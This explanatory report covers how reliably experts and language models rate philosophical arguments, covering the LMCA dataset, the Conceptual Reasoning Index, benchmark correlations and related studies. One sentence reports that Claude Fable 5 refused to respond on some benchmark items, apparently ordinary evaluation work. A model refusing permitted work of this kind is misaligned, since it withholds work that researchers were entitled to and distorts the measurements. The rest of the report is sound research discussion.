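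Discussion reduced the great majority of large disagreements to .30 or less. The most direct evidence that people can agree about an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion is a single case, in which the raters agreed closely on how strong a critique was but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right.

Three large disagreements remained. In one, the two sides read a text differently and each continued to find the other's reading implausible. The other two were about substance:

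- **Freedom.** The position says that poverty doesn't make people unfree, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to call only one of them unfree. Three raters gave the critique between .70 and .78 overall, but Cooper gave it .35. They differed over how compelling the intuition was.
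- **Housing quotas.** The position says that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique says that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from .13 to .70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it overrides people's choices, so the raters had to decide whether the critique added anything that the position hadn't already taken into account.

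The dispute about freedom resembles the one between Alice and Bob because both depend on how much an intuition should count. Separate scores help raters agree about relevance, clarity and obvious mistakes, but they don't determine how much weight an intuition deserves. Cooper and colleagues admit that their intuitions affected their ratings of such arguments, but say this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did.

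### Whose standard the ratings represent

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The dataset has 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 critiques, more than half, have only one rating. Doing well on the full dataset therefore largely means agreeing with Cooper.

Several colleagues also mostly agree with Cooper, but they are a small and similar group. Cooper and colleagues' 2026 announcement lists all four people who rated the full set of 52 test critiques as researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The raters also wrote some of the critiques. Cooper and colleagues report that the long critiques they wrote themselves are nearly always strong, and that raters don't see where a critique came from but can often guess whether a language model wrote it. The team's critiques may well be better, but an outsider's ratings would be more convincing evidence of that.

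Conformity is a smaller worry. People who spend eight hours in meetings together may give in just to finish, whatever their instructions say. But the team kept the original ratings, which were already fairly close. Cooper's distance from the final average also fell from .123 to .077 when she rechecked most of her ratings, before she had seen anyone else's. She could consult language models' judgments, but thought that rechecking helped much more than the models did. So many of the early differences were probably oversights, which discussion would be right to remove.

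Even perfect agreement would show only that the ratings are reliable. If all six raters preferred crisp logical refutations to appeals to intuition, they would agree with one another but could all undervalue objections like Bob's. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a language model trained on the ratings became better at predicting the ratings of new critiques, including reworded ones. So the ratings follow a pattern that depends on more than wording, but a consistent personal taste would also produce such a pattern.

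Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. They conclude only that rating arguments instead of conclusions can substantially reduce subjectivity, not eliminate it. To support even this, they need to compare the raters' agreement on arguments with their agreement on the conclusions of the same debates, which they haven't reported. If the six colleagues who rated the arguments also agree about utilitarianism and free will, their agreement about arguments is weaker evidence that rating arguments reduces subjectivity. Cooper and colleagues could check by asking each rater how probable each position is before the rater reads the critiques.

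A study of independent philosophers from rival schools would be better still. Researchers could ask ten utilitarians and ten of their opponents to rate the same critiques, half attacking utilitarianism and half attacking its rivals. If the ratings of two philosophers from the same camp correlated at .60 on average, an average correlation of .55 across camps would mean that agreement had little to do with the philosophers' conclusions. An average of .20 across camps would mean that most of the agreement within a camp came from shared opinions. The study still couldn't detect a mistake that both camps make.

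The closest thing to such a panel is the jury of the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which includes David Chalmers, John Hawthorne and Hilary Greaves. They are assessing philosophy essays written mainly by AI, and the organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. If the organizers published each judge's scores, readers could see how far the judges agreed, which they can't learn from a list of winners.

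### Agreement in other research on arguments

Computational linguists have also collected many ratings of everyday arguments, mostly with much less agreement. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) describes a common scheme that divides an argument's quality into cogency (how well the premises support the conclusion), effectiveness (how persuasive the argument is), and reasonableness (how much it helps to resolve the issue). Researchers usually report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

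*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) uses a dataset in which three experts scored posts from debate websites on 15 features, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Their agreement (alpha) ranged from .26 for emotional appeal to .51 for overall quality. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) reports that the researchers chose these three experts from seven because they agreed with each other in a pilot study. Three experts chosen at random would probably have agreed less.

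Members of the public agree even less. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes a study by Shai Gretz and colleagues in which online workers judged whether they would recommend an argument to a friend preparing a speech. The average kappa was .12.

Some researchers avoid rating scales by asking which of two arguments is better. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, collected 41,859 such judgments of 1,271 arguments from online workers. To turn choices like these into a ranking, researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ and assumes that

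$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

An argument with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. The model can rank all the arguments on a topic even if nobody compares every pair. But as Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) note in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, only one worker judged each pair, so there is no measure of how much people agreed, and the precise ranking could hide a great deal of disagreement.

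Essay markers can agree much more closely. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), two people marked 120 school essays, and their alpha ranged from .77 to .95 depending on the criterion. It was lowest for relevance, which is a little discouraging for LMCA, since centrality is a kind of relevance. School essays also probably vary more in quality than serious philosophical arguments do.

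Experts rating debate posts had an alpha of .51, which is roughly the reliability of one expert's score, so it can be loosely compared with the .72 implied by LMCA's ceiling. LMCA's higher reliability may come partly from its detailed rubric and the time its raters spent, and partly from the raters' similar outlook and the many obviously bad critiques.

### The missing comparison with intelligence

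Nobody appears to have given the LMCA critiques to people whose intelligence they also measured. The existing raters are too few and too similar to reveal a correlation. Researchers would need several hundred people of varied ability, and could score each person by how closely their ratings match the experts'. The Argument Evaluation Test works in much the same way, but its items are very short exchanges that omit most of the context philosophical arguments depend on.

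Researchers could use the separate scores to see where intelligence matters most. More intelligent people might be much better at seeing why the critique of Aunt Dahlia's premise 1 fails, but no closer to the experts on how much the comparison of the two people without legs should count. An overall correlation would hide this difference. Researchers could also ask people for their own view of each position, to check whether they rate critiques higher when they want them to succeed.

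At 5 to 15 minutes each, 50 critiques would take volunteers between 4 and 12 hours, and they would start to guess as they tired. A set of 12 would take one to three hours, but might be too short to measure anyone reliably. The texts also demand careful reading, so a correlation with intelligence could partly reflect reading comprehension. Researchers could check for this by including a separate reading test and some critiques that are easy to read but hard to judge.

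## Tests of language models on conceptual reasoning

Rating 50 critiques would exhaust most volunteers, but language models can rate hundreds, and researchers have already given many models general tests of ability. Researchers can therefore compare how well models judge philosophical arguments with how well they do on other mental tasks, a comparison that is missing for people.

Even so, a correlation across models isn't the same as *g* across people. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary correlate because both grow with age. Two separate abilities of language models could likewise correlate because companies improve both every year. Models from one company also share data and training methods, so 40 models are much weaker evidence than 40 unrelated people. If models did worse on philosophy than on coding, that might only be because companies train them more on coding, which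 sells better.

### How strongly AI benchmarks correlate with one another

Any correlation between conceptual reasoning and other abilities has to be compared with the usual correlation between tests of models, which AI researchers call benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models and not on their exact scores. If *n* models take two benchmarks without ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

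$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs was .73. It was .79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and .68 for benchmarks of different types. A test of conceptual reasoning would therefore have to correlate with other benchmarks at well below .68 to look unusual.

These figures are rough. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and with so few, two unrelated benchmarks would correlate at .70 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that release dates inflate the correlations, since a model from 2019 will do worse than a model from 2025 on almost anything. If two benchmarks each correlated with release date at .85 and were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate with each other at .72. The typical correlation could therefore arise without any general ability, as long as scores on both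 benchmarks improve over time.

Models can also differ in ways largely unrelated to general ability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (September 2026) analyzed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without information about each benchmark's purpose, the analysis found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. But six of the benchmarks covered general reasoning and the other ten came from a safety suite, so the analysis had little chance of finding a separate dimension for philosophical judgment. It also found that a test of social stereotyping, usually grouped with the safety tests, depended mostly on general reasoning, which shows that a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests.

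### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues combined three tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index:

- **LMCA (60% of the index)** is the collection of critiques with expert ratings. A model's score is its correlation with those ratings, multiplied by 100.
- **ACCoRD (20%)** checks whether a model's probabilities and preferences on conceptual issues are consistent with each other.
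- **DTBench (20%)** has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. They concern situations like Newcomb's problem, in which something predicts the model's behavior accurately, or in which the model deals with near copies of itself.

In one kind of ACCoRD item, one copy of a model estimates the probability of A and another copy estimates the probability of "A and B". The first probability must be at least as high as the second. If one copy gives a 40% chance that fish are conscious, and another gives a 45% chance that fish are conscious and that eating them is wrong, at least one answer is mistaken. Neither copy has access to the other's answer, so a model can fail just because its answers vary from one run to the next, which means that ACCoRD partly measures reliability.

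Models wrote the nearly 14,000 items in ACCoRD, and the index uses only the 567 that the team checked by hand.

DTBench is closer to an ordinary exam, because its scored questions have correct answers. A question about what to do in Newcomb's problem would have no agreed answer, since philosophers are split over it. Another 130 questions, about a model's own attitudes to decision theory, don't count toward the index. A high score shows that a model can reason about strange situations, which is useful in philosophy but isn't the same as weighing considerations on a question that nobody can settle.

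Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two tests. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 91 (.6 × 85 + .2 × 100 + .2 × 100). As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen at a roughly constant rate since late 2024, so the leading score may be higher now.

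In August, Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, while the best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were still well below their ceilings. Models may be worse at open questions than at questions with answers, or the decision theory questions may just have been too easy. The overall score doesn't show such differences between benchmarks. A model with 60 on LMCA, 80 on ACCoRD and 95 on DTBench would get 71 overall, and so would a model with 65, 65 and 95, although the second is better at judging arguments.

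### Whether more capable models judge arguments better

In the most detailed published ranking, from 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 42 models on an earlier version of LMCA. For each pair of critiques of the same position, a model got no penalty if it ranked them in the same order as Emery Cooper, and a penalty equal to the difference between Cooper's two scores if it reversed them. For example, Cooper gave the two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs 0 and 1, so a model that preferred the one scored 0 would get the maximum penalty of 1. GPT-5 did best, with an average penalty of .080, compared with .173 for random ratings.

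Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. The size comparison is particularly useful because OpenAI released different sizes of the same model on the same day, so release date can't explain the difference:

| Release | Full model | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | .127 | .128 | .173 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | .080 | .103 | .152 |

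Each figure has a margin of error of about .02, so the first two GPT-4.1 models are effectively tied, but both nano models did clearly worse. Making a model larger seems to improve its judgment of philosophical arguments as well as its other abilities.

The best test of the link would be a rank correlation between LMCA scores and a measure of general capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's analysis had a median rank correlation of .90 with the index, though one was as low as .46. Cooper and colleagues say that their ranking agreed with other general rankings, but they give no correlation. GPT-5, which came first on LMCA, had also set a record of 150.0 on the Epoch index, according to Epoch AI, but one model is not enough to calculate a rank correlation.

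Release date can serve as a crude substitute for general capability. The names of 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models in the 2025 ranking include a full date. Among these, newer models tended to judge philosophical arguments more accurately (rank correlation .61). The correlation rises to .91 among the 12 models left after excluding the seven small ones (those called mini, nano or haiku). A strong link between this skill and general capability could explain the pattern, but the same pattern would appear if the two were separate abilities and companies had improved both at a steady pace.

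The August 2026 results fit less neatly. Cooper and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on the Epoch index when it came out in June, but it scored lower than Opus 5 on conceptual reasoning. Fable 5's conceptual reasoning score also includes some of Opus 5's answers, which the team used wherever Fable 5 refused to respond.

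These exceptions are weaker evidence than they seem. Ordinary benchmarks correlate with one another at only about .73, so the best model on one often isn't the best on another. The leading models are also close together in general capability, just as philosophers are in intelligence, so small differences on one test can change their order. The exceptions would be stronger evidence if the same models kept doing worse on new conceptual tests by different authors.

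The LessWrong user williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that AIs' relative weakness at conceptual reasoning is "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities". If this means that conceptual reasoning scores are unrelated to capability, the 2025 ranking contradicts it. It could also mean that a model's conceptual reasoning *relative to* its other abilities is unrelated to its overall capability. That would be compatible with a strong correlation between conceptual reasoning scores and capability, because on any test, the part of a score that capability doesn't predict will be nearly unrelated to capability.

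### Why extended reasoning barely helped in 2025

A model may score low because it lacks the ability, because it has the ability but doesn't use it with that prompt or training (which AI researchers call under-elicitation), or because the test marks good answers as bad. Only a lack of ability would show that judgment lags behind general capability.

Many models can work through a problem at length before they answer, which has greatly improved their results in maths and coding. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without this extended reasoning. The reasoning version was better in six pairs, worse in three and equal in one. On average, reasoning reduced the penalty by only about .001, compared with a gap of .093 between random ratings and GPT-5.

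Their best guess is that companies mainly train extended reasoning on maths and code, where a computer can check the answers, and that the benefits don't carry over to philosophy. That is plausible, but the models without extended reasoning also wrote out an analysis before giving their scores, so the comparison was between some reasoning and more of it.

In one of its worst mistakes, Claude Opus 4 gave .90 overall to the critique that Aunt Dahlia's first premise already contains an "ought", which the human raters had scored at or near zero. Opus 4 noted that the premise describes a belief, which is why the critique fails, but still wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and praised the critique as insightful. The relevant fact was already in its answer, so more processing power might not have helped. Cooper and colleagues found that giving models rated examples made them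 reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures, which suggests that at least part of the problem was elicitation.

Newer models may benefit more from reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a small test in which written reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's penalty from .065 to .050, and that of the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B from .108 to .100. Some of this gain could have come from averaging, since the researchers combined three attempts when the models wrote out their reasoning. Still, Opus 4.8's penalty fell by nearly a quarter, which suggests that extended reasoning has some use in philosophy.

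### A judge that improved with a few hundred ratings

The same researchers then trained Qwen to predict the experts' ratings as a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning. The training increased the probability that the model gave to digits near the expert's rating. They repeated this five times, each time training on some of the critiques and testing on the rest.

Before training, Qwen often overrated bad critiques, especially those written by language models. One test set had 58 critiques written by language models that the expert had rated .10 or lower, and Qwen rated 29% of them .90 or higher. It did the same for only 10% of the equally bad critiques written by people. After training on about 340 rated critiques, it rated none of the bad critiques that high.

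Training also improved Qwen's ordering of the critiques in all five tests, and closed about half the gap between it and Opus 4.8. In one test its penalty fell from .111 to .076, and longer training lowered it to .053. General harshness can't explain the better ordering, because marking every critique down by the same amount would leave their order unchanged.

A few hundred ratings seem far too few to teach a model philosophy, so the researchers conclude that Qwen already had much of the necessary ability and had given fluent nonsense high marks mainly because it wasn't using that ability. Qwen may instead have learned a shortcut. Cooper and colleagues had warned that a model could do well on their dataset by recognizing who wrote a critique, since the ones from language models are disproportionately weak. The improvement carried over to reworded critiques, so the shortcut can't have been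 wording alone, but Qwen may still have learned Cooper's tastes. The bad critiques from models were also harder than average to judge, because the team had selected them partly because they had fooled earlier AI judges.

The researchers could test the trained model against the judgments of philosophers who had no part in the dataset, to see whether it has better judgment or is only better at imitating Cooper. Even without that test, the result makes any correlation across models harder to interpret. Learning to rate critiques presumably did little for Qwen's maths or coding. If one company trains its models this way and another doesn't, their LMCA scores could differ a great deal even if the models are equally capable in general. Stanovich would call the training mindware, and a study of human judgment would have the same problem if some participants had taken a course in evaluating arguments.

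### Definitions and counterexamples

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case it gets wrong, as Gettier did with knowledge. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do this. Drucker wrote a simple definition for each of 20 concepts, such as friend, weed and lying. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the process repeated.

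Some of the counterexamples were good. A model challenged the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" by describing a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Everyone who rated this agreed that poker is still a game. Many of the others failed. A model challenged a definition of neighbors as people who live in close proximity by describing a rural family whose nearest neighbor is two miles away, but the raters replied that two miles can be close in the countryside.

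The five human raters were a philosopher (Drucker), a linguist (Mahowald) and three graduate students in philosophy. They and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the same 60 counterexamples. On average the people accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and Opus, Opus accepted the counterexample and the person rejected it. Opus thus seems to share Qwen's tendency to be too generous, unless the people were too strict.

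The raters didn't agree with each other closely enough to settle which it was. Agreement (kappa) between pairs of raters ranged from .10 to .38 and averaged .27. Individual raters agreed with Opus slightly more, at .33 on average, and their majority verdict agreed with it at .42. The raters agreed with each other much less than the LMCA raters seem to. In one case, Opus accepted children's make-believe as a game without fixed rules, but four of the five raters said it wasn't a game. Opus supported its view by citing psychologists and game theorists, which would earn no credit under the LMCA rubric, but many ordinary speakers would agree with Opus.

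The models did badly at improving the definitions. In games that mixed models from three companies, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds. Opus rated the definitions as more accurate for the first two rounds, then saw little further improvement. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. That fall could reflect better definitions, which have fewer valid counterexamples, but the longer definitions were mostly lists of special cases. The prompt also asked for a counterexample in every round, and a human philosopher given the same task would eventually offer bad ones too.

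This looks more like a gap in ability than the Qwen result does. When Opus 4.5 played both roles, only 36% of its counterexamples over ten rounds were valid, even though Opus was also the judge and was more lenient than the human raters. In the mixed games, which included weaker models, 21% were valid. The longer games probably explain part of the difference, since the share of valid counterexamples falls over time. The size of the gap is also unclear without a human comparison. Philosophers have improved definitions of concepts like causation over decades, but Drucker and Mahowald didn't test how well philosophers do in a few hours.

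### When the answer format lowers the score

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt et al., July 2026) tested models on arguments from encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The models received either the premises or the conclusion of an argument and had to supply the other. Another model compared their answers with a reference answer. The results at first seemed to show a further gap in ability.

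The scores combine precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Twelve models scored between .39 and .51, where 1 is perfect. But the models were prompted to list every conclusion the premises supported, and the reference answer usually had only one. A model that listed four conclusions, including the right one, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of .25, for a score of .40. A model that did this every time would always find the right conclusion but still rank near the bottom. A model that split a two-part conclusion into two correct halves could get 0.

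When Kierans and colleagues told five models how many premises to list, scores on those questions rose sharply, from .51 to .66 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from .49 to .67 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking for only the most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1 to .67 but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro to .20. Every model scored between .65 and .68 in its best format. The original ranking mostly reflected which models happened to answer in the expected form, so correlating it with general capability would have revealed little about moral reasoning.

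Format may not explain all of GPT-5.1's lead. When Kierans and colleagues gave all five models the same improved instructions, GPT-5.1 still led by about .09, mainly because it was better at supplying conclusions. This could be a real difference in ability, or it could come from the model that did the marking. That model agreed only moderately with a human marker (a kappa of .52), and the team had chosen it using answers from just two other models.

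This test wouldn't measure judgment on open questions even if the marking were perfect. Removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered the scores and often raised them, probably because the models already knew these famous arguments. Bob's trolley objection is standard textbook material, so a model can supply its missing conclusion from memory without judging how much the objection should count. Nobody has yet given the same questions to philosophers, so it isn't clear whether .65 is a poor score.
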